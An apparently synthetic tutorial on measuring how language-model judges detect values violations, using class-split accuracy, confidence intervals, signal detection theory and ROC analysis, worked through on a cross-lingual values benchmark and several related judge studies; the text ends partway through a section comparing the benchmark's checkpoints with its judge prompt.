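# Accuracy on appropriate and inappropriate samples: how to tell whether a small language model detects value violations or passes almost everything

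## Computing the two accuracies and reading them

A language model can act as a judge that decides whether an answer to a question respects accepted values. An answer that respects them is values-appropriate, and one that breaks them is values-inappropriate, or a violation for short. The judge passes the answers it considers appropriate and flags the rest. Its overall accuracy can look respectable even if it misses most violations, so an evaluator also needs its accuracy on each kind of answer.

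A judge is correct when it passes an appropriate answer or flags a violation. It is wrong when it flags an appropriate answer (a false positive) or passes a violation (a false negative). Overall accuracy is the total number of correct verdicts divided by the number of samples. Class-split accuracy uses the same verdicts and labels but measures accuracy separately for appropriate and inappropriate samples.

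The worked example uses X-Value, a benchmark from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Cross-lingual Values Assessment* (2026). Each sample pairs a question about a public issue with an answer. The judge model classifies the answer as values-appropriate (0) or values-inappropriate (1), and the evaluator compares that verdict with the annotators' label. The revised version has 4,750 samples in 14 languages.

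### The formulas and the missing class share

Let n₀ be the number of values-appropriate samples and n₁ the number of values-inappropriate ones. Then

$$\text{Acc0} = \frac{\text{appropriate answers passed}}{n_0} \qquad \text{Acc1} = \frac{\text{violations flagged}}{n_1}$$

The gap is Acc0 minus Acc1, in percentage points. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by class share:

$$\text{Acc} = w_0 \cdot \text{Acc0} + (1 - w_0) \cdot \text{Acc1}, \qquad w_0 = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}$$

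Much of the literature on judge models takes its names for these quantities from diagnostic testing, which can confuse readers because the names depend on which class is called "positive". If "positive" means a violation, Acc1 is the sensitivity (or true positive rate) and Acc0 is the specificity (or true negative rate); if it means an acceptable answer, the names are swapped. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that relabelling the classes only swaps the two numbers, and that neither depends on how many samples of each class the test set contains.

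For Qwen-3.5-2B, a model of about two billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, Chen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 52.60%, an Acc0 of 97.67% and an Acc1 of 28.07%. The gap between Acc0 and Acc1 is 69.60 points. The model recognises nearly every appropriate answer but misses almost three in four violations. The overall accuracy alone doesn't show this, because random guessing, which would get about half of each class right, would score about the same.

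The paper does not state how many samples carry each label. The three accuracies are enough to work it out, because an average of two known numbers can land on 52.60 only with one particular weighting. Solving the weighted average for w₀ gives

$$w_0 = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{Acc1}}{\text{Acc0} - \text{Acc1}} = \frac{52.60 - 28.07}{97.67 - 28.07} = \frac{24.53}{69.60} \approx 0.352$$

So about 35% of the samples are appropriate and 65% inappropriate, or roughly 1,674 and 3,076 out of 4,750. Rounding has little effect on this result. Each published figure is accurate to within 0.005 of a point, so the error in w₀ is at most 0.01 divided by the gap between the two accuracies, which here amounts to less than one sample either way. The method works poorly for a model with a small gap. With a gap of one point, rounding alone could move the recovered share by a full percentage point in either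 direction, so an evaluator with several models' results on the same samples should calculate the share from the model with the largest gap.

### What a judge scores without reading anything

A constant labeller is a hypothetical judge that gives every sample the same label. Its overall accuracy equals that label's share of the test set.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | Share of samples passed |
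|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inappropriate" | about 65% | 0% | 100% | −100 | 0% |
| Always "appropriate" | about 35% | 100% | 0% | +100 | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 52.60% | 97.67% | 28.07% | +69.60 | 81% |

The first row shows that a program that prints "inappropriate" 4,750 times would beat Qwen-3.5-2B by about 12 points of overall accuracy, and would also beat the larger 4B, 9B and 35B-A3B models of the same family. Such a program would be useless in practice, so its higher score reflects how overall accuracy behaves at this class share and is little evidence about the models. Collot and colleagues make the general point that a classifier can earn high accuracy on a heavily imbalanced set by predicting the majority class. X-Value is less imbalanced than the sets they have in mind, and most of its samples are violations, whereas violations are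 rare in most safety data.

Appropriate samples are the minority in X-Value, so a bias toward answering "appropriate" lowers overall accuracy enough to look bad. The same bias would raise overall accuracy on a test set where most answers are acceptable.

The gap between the two accuracies shows which way a judge leans and how far, but not how accurate it is. A judge with 95% on both classes and a judge with 50% on both have a gap of zero, and a gap of 35 points could mean 95% and 60% or 40% and 5%. Reports should therefore always give the two accuracies next to the gap.

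### The 2B model's outcome table

The four outcome counts follow from the class sizes and the two accuracies. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives the number of correctly classified positives as sensitivity times the number of positives, with a matching formula for the negatives. For Qwen-3.5-2B, Acc0 times 1,674 gives 1,635 appropriate answers passed. Acc1 times 3,076 gives 863.4 inappropriate answers flagged, but neither neighbouring whole number reproduces the reported Acc1 of 28.07%: 863 of 3,076 rounds to 28.06% and 864 to 28.09%. If one inappropriate sample is removed, 863 of 3,075 does round to 28.07%, and the overall accuracy becomes 2,498 of 4,749, or 52.60%. The simplest explanation is that one of the model's answers was not scored.

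| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values-appropriate | 1,635 | 39 | 1,674 |
| Values-inappropriate | 2,212 | 863 | 3,075 |
| Total | 3,847 | 902 | 4,749 |

These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so the true counts could differ by a sample or so. Evaluators can run such checks on other people's results with *mlscorecheck* (2023), a software package that takes the class sizes and rounded scores and tests whether any whole-number counts of correct classifications could have produced those scores. In its illustration, a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, of which 81 and 850 are classified correctly, giving an accuracy of 0.8464. A paper that reported a noticeably different accuracy with the same sensitivity and F1 score (a summary of precision and sensitivity) would fail the test.

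Qwen-3.5-2B passes 3,847 of the 4,749 samples, or 81%. It flags the other 902, and 863 of those flags (96%) fall on violations. Its passes are much less reliable. Of the 3,847 answers it passed, 2,212 (57%) are violations, so on this test set a pass is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Those last percentages belong to the test set as much as to the model. The general formula for the share of items a judge approves, which appears in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reads in the notation used here

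$$\text{share passed} = w_0 \cdot \text{Acc0} + (1 - w_0)(1 - \text{Acc1})$$

If Qwen-3.5-2B kept the same two accuracies but only 5% of the answers were violations, it would pass 96% of all answers. It would still miss 72% of the violations. Only 39% of its flags would be correct, because appropriate answers would so outnumber violations that the 2.3% flagged by mistake would exceed the violations caught. Its overall accuracy would be 94%, compared with 95% for the labeller that always outputs "appropriate".

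The same formula shows what happens when someone estimates the share of acceptable answers by counting the judge's passes. With Qwen-3.5-2B as the judge, the estimate for X-Value would be 81%, while the share was 35% according to the annotators. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the limiting case, a judge that approves every response and so returns a perfect score whatever the true quality. The paper's remedy starts from the same two class accuracies, estimated on human-labelled samples.

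*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of high overall accuracy hiding a poor Acc1. In the study, 14 language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. Human experts marked each piece of feedback on a subset of the programs as valid or invalid. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid, a pattern close to that of Qwen-3.5-2B. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those two rates would have an overall accuracy of about 91%, and one that always said "valid" would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but had the lowest rate on valid feedback, 83.8%. Its overall accuracy works out at about 82%, so an evaluator who chose by that figure would reject the judge that was best at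 detecting bad feedback.

Jain and colleagues studied feedback on code, which is quite different from value judgments, and they leave open whether their result holds in other domains. The same arithmetic can be used for value judgments either way.

### What the first version of X-Value could not show

When X-Value first appeared, in February 2026, it covered 18 languages and 5,443 pairs, and Chen and colleagues split the samples by difficulty. They counted a sample as easy if three advanced models (Qwen3-Plus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro) had agreed on its label, and as hard if the models had disagreed or if their shared verdict had differed from the human one. They reported each model's accuracy on the easy samples, the hard samples and the whole set, but not on each label separately.

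As expected, most models scored higher on easy samples than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 81.89% on easy samples and 59.03% on hard ones. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored lower on easy samples (51.40%) than on hard ones (56.13%). With 1,989 easy and 3,454 hard samples, this 4.7-point difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

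A model that gives almost every sample the same label could produce such a reversal. If a model always gives the same label, its accuracy on any subset is the share of samples in that subset for which the label is correct. If Qwen3-1.7B always gave one label, and that label was correct for 51% of the easy samples and 56% of the hard ones, it would get the published scores regardless of difficulty.

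The results for single languages make this reading look more plausible. Qwen3-1.7B scored 24.59% on easy German samples and 29.51% on easy Thai samples. Random guessing between two labels should get about half right and is unlikely to produce scores this low, even with some 60 samples in each set. A judge that keeps giving the rarer label would produce such scores. On the hard samples, the model scored 65.16% in German and 66.39% in Thai. The Thai score is the best of the five Qwen3 models tested, ahead of one with 235 billion parameters.

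Chen and colleagues noticed that small models beat large ones on some hard subsets, and suggested that larger models struggle to reconcile local values with global ones. That may be part of it, but it does not explain why the same small model trails the largest by 57 points on the easy Thai samples. Both results would make sense if the small model gave nearly every sample the same label. They might also make sense if it confused the codes 0 and 1 on some inputs, or if the samples it finds hard are mostly not the ones that were hard for the three models used to sort them. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, or which label the model would have favoured, since always passing and always flagging give the same scores if the class shares are swapped. Reporting Acc0 and Acc1 for each subset would have shown whether the model favoured a label and which one, because a nearly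 constant answer puts one figure near 100% and the other near zero.

### How sure the figures are

Every accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of samples, and after a split each rests on fewer of them. Chen and colleagues print no intervals, but the outcome table is enough to compute them. For k correct verdicts out of n, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs between

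$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down near 0% and 100%, which is where a lopsided judge spends its time: a judge that gets 18 out of 18 right receives an interval of zero width.

For the gap, an evaluator can combine the two Wilson intervals by a method due to the statistician Robert Newcombe. Write L₀ and U₀ for the lower and upper limits of Acc0, and L₁ and U₁ for those of Acc1. The lower limit of the gap is

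$$\text{gap} - \sqrt{(\text{Acc0} - L_0)^2 + (U_1 - \text{Acc1})^2}$$

and the upper limit is

$$\text{gap} + \sqrt{(U_0 - \text{Acc0})^2 + (\text{Acc1} - L_1)^2}$$

The table below applies this calculation to Qwen-3.5-2B on the whole benchmark, and then to a single cell of 50 samples. X-Value aims for 50 pairs in each combination of language and issue domain, and Chen and colleagues map overall accuracy for each of these cells. With the benchmark's average class share, a cell would hold about 18 appropriate answers and 32 violations. A model that performed there as Qwen-3.5-2B does overall would get 17 or 18 of the appropriate answers right (the table uses 18) and 9 of the violations.

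| | Whole benchmark | 95% interval | Cell of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc0 | 97.7% (1,635 of 1,674) | 96.8 to 98.3% | 100% (18 of 18) | 82 to 100% |
| Acc1 | 28.1% (863 of 3,075) | 26.5 to 29.7% | 28.1% (9 of 32) | 16 to 45% |
| Gap | 69.6 points | 67.8 to 71.3 | 71.9 points | 47 to 84 |

Sampling error on the whole benchmark is too small to plausibly explain a gap of 70 points. In a single cell the lean is still clear, but the size of the gap is uncertain over a range of nearly 40 points, and a 20-point difference between two cells' gaps may be due to sampling error alone. The mix of appropriate and inappropriate samples can also vary between cells. If a cell held only five appropriate answers and the model passed all five, its true Acc0 could still be as low as 57%. Evaluators who publish cell-level results should therefore report n₀ and n₁ for each cell, and merge cells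 by language or domain until each class has at least a few hundred samples. Even with 200 samples, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

These intervals assume that the samples are independent and the labels are correct, and both assumptions are optimistic. For the first version, Chen and colleagues collected two answers to each question, one ordinary and one likely to offend. If both answers to a question are in the test set, the evaluator gets a better interval by resampling whole questions with their answers and using the spread of the recomputed gaps. In that version, the researchers also ran the open models with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so a second run would have given slightly different verdicts on the same samples. Repeating the run a few times shows how much the verdicts vary.

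### Answers that contain no verdict

A judge model sometimes fails to give a usable verdict. X-Value has two prompts for the judge. The definition-only prompt gives a short definition of an appropriate answer and asks for a JSON record with a 0 or 1 in one field and a reason in the other. The rubric prompt divides the judgment into checkpoints, each covering one way an answer can fail, and asks for several such records, stage by stage, with a result for each checkpoint. A small model may leave out a field, write "appropriate" where the program expects a digit, or answer in prose. The evaluator then has to decide how to handle the sample, and that choice can change both accuracies.

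The most damaging way to handle unreadable answers is to silently give them a default label. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on readable answers in both classes, and 10% of its answers in each class are unreadable. If the program counts every unreadable answer as "appropriate", Acc0 becomes 82% and Acc1 becomes 72%. The default alone causes this ten-point gap, which equals the share of unreadable answers. Defaulting to "inappropriate" creates the same gap in the opposite direction.

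Failure rates of about this size do occur. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no label because fields were missing or did not match. The researchers reduced this to 3.5% by mapping words such as "incorrect" onto the expected label and matching misquoted feedback to its original. They estimated each feedback-writing model's share of valid feedback from a majority vote of the 14 judges, and the repairs reduced the largest error in those estimates from 14.8% to 4.8%.

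Dropping unreadable answers instead of assigning a default inflates a model's accuracy if those answers fall mostly on samples it would have got wrong. Chen and colleagues state no rule for unreadable answers, but the published percentages suggest that at least some were excluded. Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.90% on the easy English samples of the first version. That subset has 135 samples, and no whole number of correct answers out of 135 gives this percentage, but 81 out of 133 does. Its German score of 24.59% matches 15 correct out of 61, although that subset has 62 samples.

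It is better to keep three counts for each class: passed, flagged and no readable verdict. The evaluator computes Acc0 and Acc1 over all the samples in each class and counts unreadable answers as errors, since a judge that returns no verdict has neither passed an acceptable sample nor flagged a violation. The report also gives the accuracies on readable answers alone and the number of unreadable answers in each class. If the evaluator repairs outputs or asks the model again, they should fix the rule for doing so before anyone looks at the labels, and report the counts before and after. The evaluator also computes two extremes for the gap between the accuracies, one treating every unreadable answer as a pass and the other treating every one as a flag. For Qwen-3.5-2B, which apparently has one missing answer, the extremes differ by about 0.03 points if the sample was a violation.

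## Telling a strict threshold from an inability to detect

A judge that passes most violations may be unable to tell them from appropriate answers, or it may tell them apart fairly well but flag only the clearest cases. The gap between Acc0 and Acc1 can be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Lowering the threshold for flagging helps a judge that requires too much evidence. It does not help a judge that cannot distinguish the classes, because that judge would flag extra appropriate answers at the same rate as extra violations.

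Signal detection theory measures a model's threshold separately from its ability to detect violations. The theory comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli. Its standard textbooks are Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory* (2005), and Cacioli (2026) draws on both to study language models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to models that check recommendations for errors, where accuracy can change because the model distinguishes errors better or because it flags recommendations more readily.

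### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that the judge's evidence of a violation in each answer can be expressed as a single number. Violations produce more evidence on average than appropriate answers, but the two distributions overlap. The judge flags an answer when its evidence exceeds the threshold. A higher threshold raises Acc0 and lowers Acc1 without changing how well the judge can tell the classes apart.

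In the simplest version, both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Two proportions then fix the whole picture. The hit rate H is another name for Acc1, and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − Acc0, the share of appropriate answers flagged. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

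$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The discriminability d′ is the distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the distributions coincide. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means, and a positive value means the judge is reluctant to flag. Much of the literature calls d′ "sensitivity", but in diagnostic testing that word means the hit rate, so readers need to check which one a paper means.

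The table compares Qwen-3.5-2B with two invented judges that have the same gap. Its last column gives the balanced accuracy (the mean of Acc0 and Acc1) that each judge would reach with its threshold at the midpoint.

| Judge | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | 84.8% | 15.2% | 69.6 | 0 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 97.67% | 28.07% | 69.6 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 76% |
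| Sharp but very strict | 99.98% | 30.4% | 69.6 | 3.00 | 2.01 | 93% |

The judge in the first row flags 15.2% of all samples, regardless of content. The judge in the last row separates the classes almost perfectly, but its threshold is so high that it misses 70% of the violations. The gap does not distinguish these judges. Acc0 is the main way to distinguish them, because near 100% a difference of two points corresponds to a large difference in d′.

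Balanced accuracy has a similar limitation. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool at the right times, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. The models separate the two kinds of example about equally well, but Gemma needs a lower threshold for calling the tool and Phi needs a higher one.

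### The calculation for Qwen-3.5-2B

From the reconstructed outcome table, Qwen-3.5-2B flags 863 of 3,075 violations and 39 of 1,674 appropriate answers. The hit rate is 0.281 and the false-alarm rate 0.023, so

$$d' = z(0.281) - z(0.023) = -0.58 - (-1.99) = 1.41$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.58 - 1.99) = 1.29$$

The threshold lies 1.99 standard deviations above the average appropriate answer and 0.58 above the average violation, so the model passes a typical violation. If the threshold moved down to the midpoint between these averages, the model would pass 76% of the appropriate answers and flag 76% of the violations, and its balanced accuracy would rise from 63% to 76%. It would catch about 2,300 violations instead of 863, but would also produce about 400 false positives instead of 39.

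The 95% confidence interval for d′ is roughly 1.27 to 1.55. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is based on only 39 answers. If the true number were twice as large, d′ would be 1.10. Labelling errors could also shift d′, since a few dozen wrong labels among the appropriate samples would noticeably change the false-alarm rate.

In small subsets, the formulas can fail because a rate can be exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. This happens in the 50-sample cell from the previous section, which has no false positives among its 18 appropriate answers. Cacioli uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each class total. With 9 of the cell's 32 violations flagged, the corrected d′ is 1.38.

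### Does the model lack discrimination?

Chen and colleagues interpret the same figures more harshly. They attribute the small models' high Acc0 to an overall bias toward "appropriate" rather than a genuine ability to discriminate, and they say the 2B model's gap indicates "an almost complete inability to detect value issues".

Qwen-3.5-2B is biased toward passing answers, with a criterion of 1.29, but its two accuracies together show that it can tell violations from appropriate answers. A high Acc0 alone would not show this. A judge that couldn't tell the two classes apart would flag both equally often, so its Acc0 and Acc1 would add up to 100%. For Qwen-3.5-2B they add up to almost 126%, and the model flags violations about twelve times as often as appropriate answers. If it had passed 97.67% of the samples regardless of content, it would have caught about 72 violations.

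Qwen-3.5-2B flagged 902 samples, and 863 of them were violations. If it had placed the same number of flags at random, about 584 would have been violations, because violations make up 65% of the samples. The actual result is more than twenty standard deviations above that.

"Almost complete inability" is therefore too strong, although a model that misses 72% of violations is still a poor detector. A positive d′ also doesn't show what the model responds to. Chen and colleagues collected two answers to each question, and uncensored open models wrote the one likely to offend. A model with little grasp of values may recognise many violations from insults, slurs or a distinctive writing style. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies would show how well such cues alone identify violations. If it matched the 2B model's d′, that d′ would be weak evidence of value judgment.

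### What one threshold leaves open

Chen and colleagues report accuracies from yes-or-no verdicts, so they measure each model at only one threshold. Lowering the threshold from very high to very low would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 1. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate would give the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gives the judge more evidence of a violation than a randomly chosen appropriate answer does. The AUC is 50% for a judge that cannot tell violations from appropriate answers and 100% for one that separates them perfectly.

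We have only one point on this curve for Qwen-3.5-2B, and many curves pass through that point. The figure of 76% is based on the curve for two normal distributions of equal width.

There is reason to doubt that the signal and noise distributions have equal widths. Cacioli tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, with 168,000 trials, and used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Answering trivia is a different task from judging values, but the same pattern could easily arise on X-Value, where some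 violations are blatant and others subtle.

An extreme version drops the smooth distributions and supposes that the model recognises some violations with certainty but cannot distinguish the others from appropriate answers. To produce the observed rates, it would have to recognise 26% of the violations and flag 2.3% of everything else by mistake. Lowering the threshold would then only add random flags.

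The table shows what each assumption implies. All four rows reproduce the published Acc0 and Acc1 exactly.

| Assumption about the evidence | Best balanced accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths (slope 1) | 76% | 84% |
| Violations vary somewhat more (slope 0.84) | 73% | 80% |
| Violations vary much more (slope 0.52) | 66% | 66% |
| Recognises 26% of violations, no evidence from the rest | 63% | 63% |

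Depending on the assumption, then, moving the threshold would gain either thirteen points of balanced accuracy or nothing. The error could also be in the opposite direction. If the appropriate answers varied more than the violations, with a slope of 1.25, the best balanced accuracy would be about 80%.

The lower rows of the table are plausible because of how Chen and colleagues selected their samples. Before human annotation, three larger models judged every candidate answer, and 10 of the 50 samples in each cell were answers that all three had called inappropriate. To pass the quality check, the human annotators had to agree on more than 95% of these. Across the benchmark, some 900 violations, about three in ten of the total, were clear to all three models. Qwen-3.5-2B flagged 28% of violations, so it may have caught the blatant ones and little else, but the published results don't show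 which violations it flagged. An evaluator with access to the three models' verdicts could check this by computing the hit rate separately for the blatant violations and the rest.

A stronger case for a flag may not produce more evidence. Dong and colleagues built a test of 1,880 questions, each of which describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A rule scores the case for "yes" from −3 to +3 according to how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal. The models answered "yes" far more often when the tool did not make things worse than when it did, but no model said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. If models that judge value violations behave the same way, a grave violation may be no more likely to exceed the threshold than a mild one.

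Dong and colleagues warn that the criterion c cannot be compared across benchmarks, because it is measured relative to the midpoint between the two classes and so depends on the mix of examples in each one. A test set with more blatant violations would move the midpoint, and the same judge would get a different c.

A positive c also doesn't prove that the judge weighs evidence cautiously, because c reflects every tendency to give one answer, including a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues separated caution from word preference by reversing the wording of their questions so that "no" meant acting. In the three Qwen3.5 models they tested this way, nearly all of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No". X-Value requires an answer of 0 or 1, and a preference for the digit 0 would have the same effect.

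### Measuring the curve

An evaluator who can see the judge's output probabilities can measure the ROC curve directly. For each sample, they compute an evidence score, the log-probability of "1" minus the log-probability of "0" at the point where the judge writes its verdict. Applying every possible threshold to these scores traces the curve. If the prompt makes the judge write its reason before the digit, the reason may already have settled the verdict, and most scores will lie near the extremes. Asking for the digit first gives a more graded score, though it may also change the verdicts.

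Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method on six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to say whether a German text was the work of a human or an AI. He took the difference in log-probability between the two answer words, averaged it over both orders of naming the options, and calculated d′ from the area under the curve:

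$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

With the plain prompt, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. Such uniform verdicts are almost useless for measuring discriminability, but the scores behind them could still be ranked. Some models ranked the texts well. Others had a d′ below zero, meaning they leaned further toward "AI" on human texts than on AI texts. A bias toward one answer cannot explain a negative d′, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount.

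In a pilot with short chat messages, Laubrock also tested four commercial models, which rated their confidence in each verdict. None of them called more than 16% of the AI messages AI, with any of five prompts. From the verdicts alone, all four would look like judges that pass almost everything. The confidence ratings separated them:

| Model | Share of AI messages called AI | Area under the ROC curve |
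|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | at most 16% | 20–34% |
| GPT-5.4 | at most 16% | 53–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at most 16% | 63–76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 16% | 69–90% |

A lower threshold would help Opus a lot, but it would make GPT-5.4-mini worse than random because that model's ratings rank the messages in reverse.

The scores behind a model's answers may still understate the information inside the model. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. On the chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while most of the models' own answers were at or below chance. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did better, with a d′ of 1.73. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is in the text and survives inside the model, but not that the model can use it to make judgments.

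Graded scores also allow a test of the theory. A change that affects only the threshold should move the criterion (c) and leave discriminability (d′) unchanged. When Laubrock told the models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts came from an AI, the criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, and he concludes that the assumption held approximately. Cacioli varied the sampling temperature instead and found that discriminability and criterion changed together. A setting that makes a judge flag more samples may therefore also change how well it discriminates.

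### Comparing judges at the same flag rate

An evaluator can compare judges with different thresholds, without assuming that scores are normally distributed, by making each judge flag the same share of the samples. The evaluator sorts each judge's scores, flags the highest ones up to that share, and computes Acc0 and Acc1 from those flags. Because all the judges flag equally many samples, one that catches more violations than another also makes fewer false positives.

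*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) applies this to toxicity labelling. It uses 1.25 million comments from news sites, each rated by several crowd raters, and counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. By that measure, 7.6% of the comments are toxic. The language models flagged far more, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 27% on a sample of 60,668 comments, and Qwen2.5-7B at 57% on the full set.

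Yue then made seven models flag as many comments as the crowd had. The two Claude models rated each comment from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated comments counted as flagged. For the five open models, Yue ranked the comments by the probability of a "toxic" answer. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24 for Haiku's own verdicts and 0.23 for Sonnet's. At the crowd's flag rate, Haiku scored 0.31 and Sonnet 0.33. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 and Granite-3.1, reached 0.30 at that rate, so comparing them with the Claude models' own verdicts would wrongly rank them above Haiku and Sonnet.

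The published figures also show how large a gap a threshold can create. Yue reports the shares of toxic and non-toxic comments that the models flag in their own verdicts. When a judge flags the same share p of comments as the crowd, both shares can be calculated from κ. The hit rate, which is the share of toxic comments flagged, is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − κ), with p = 7.5% in the sample.

| Judge | Share flagged | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | d′ |
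|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, own verdicts | 22% | 81% | 65% | 16 | 1.27 |
| Haiku, matched rate | 7.5% | 95% | 36% | 59 | 1.27 |
| Sonnet, own verdicts | 27% | 77% | 75% | 2 | 1.39 |
| Sonnet, matched rate | 7.5% | 95% | 38% | 57 | 1.34 |

Sonnet's gap grows from 2 points to 57, while its d′ hardly changes. Its d′ is also close to that of Qwen-3.5-2B on X-Value. A d′ of about 1.4 can therefore occur with almost no gap or a very large one. The similar d′ values don't show that the two models are equally capable, because the tasks may differ in difficulty.

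These numbers are more consistent with the equal-width assumption than Cacioli's are. The two points for each model imply a slope of about 0.99 for Haiku and 1.06 for Sonnet. The evidence is indirect, since the 0-to-100 rating used a different definition of toxicity from the models' own verdicts, and the two points may not lie on the same curve.

To match the annotators on X-Value, each judge would have to flag about 65% of the samples. This would also settle much of the uncertainty about Qwen-3.5-2B's evidence. At that rate, its overall accuracy would be about 77% if the distributions of its evidence for appropriate and inappropriate samples have equal widths, but about 59% if it recognises a quarter of the violations and gets no evidence from the rest. A much lower rate is more informative when violations are rare, and Yue repeats the comparison at rates from 2% to 30%.

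Matching the flag rates makes the judges flag the same share of comments overall, but they may still apply different thresholds to different kinds of text. Yue found that the language models mistake direct address for toxicity. Even at the crowd's flag rate, all seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you" or "your", 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often, so this error can produce a false trend. According to the crowd, toxicity in the sample fell by 0.16 percentage points with each level of reply. Before its flag rate was matched, Haiku's verdicts raised the slope by 1.19 points, which turned the fall into a rise. At the matched rate, the distortion was still 0.39 points.

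Most of Haiku's improvement came from the new rating question rather than the lower flag rate. When Yue used the ratings to flag 20% of the comments, close to Haiku's original share, the distortion was 0.51 points. Sonnet's distortion stayed at 1.22 points when its ratings were used to flag 30%, so its improvement came from the lower flag rate. An evaluator who changes the question to get graded scores should also test the new question at the old flag rate.

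The same problem could arise between the languages of X-Value. A judge might flag many answers in Spanish and very few in Korean, and a single threshold for the whole benchmark would hide that. A separate threshold for each language could be set so that the judge flags the same share of answers as the annotators did. This would show whether the judge ranks answers less accurately in Korean or only flags fewer of them.

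## Checking whether the labels, the prompt or the answer format cause the gap

The criterion c of 1.29 shows that Qwen-3.5-2B rarely answers "inappropriate", but leniency about values is only one possible reason. A miss means that the model's digit differs from the annotators' label. If the annotators apply a stricter standard than the prompt describes, a judge that follows the prompt exactly will miss violations. An answer format that favours the digit for "appropriate" can also cause misses. An evaluator can test for both causes before drawing conclusions about the model's standards.

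### Violations that the prompt does not mention

Under X-Value's veto rule, an answer is values-inappropriate if it fails any one of seven checkpoints. Three checkpoints apply to the whole answer and four to individual sentences. The three whole-answer checkpoints depend on whether the question raises a consensus issue, which law, science or ethics largely settles, or a pluralism issue, which has no single accepted standard. The definition-only prompt describes only some of the ways an answer can fail.

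| Checkpoint | What makes an answer fail | Does the definition-only prompt mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| B, consensus issues | Wavers on recognised values, or does not condemn a serious wrong | Partly: the answer must comply with the consensus |
| C, consensus issues | Justifies misconduct or explains how to commit it | Yes |
| D, consensus issues | Looks neutral but misleads by selecting information | No |
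| B, pluralism issues | Offends against local law or culture | Partly: the judge should consider the country's culture |
| C, pluralism issues | Leaves out opposing mainstream views | Yes |
| D, pluralism issues | Pushes one side | Yes |
| E | Contains false facts or invented examples | No |
| F | Uses a highly sensitive event as an analogy | No |
| G | Contains insults, stereotypes or inflammatory wording | Partly: on pluralism issues |
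| H | Encourages violence or self-harm, or gives dangerous advice | Partly: the answer must not incite |

Both standards therefore count a missing viewpoint as a violation on a pluralism issue, but only the annotators' standard covers fabricated facts.

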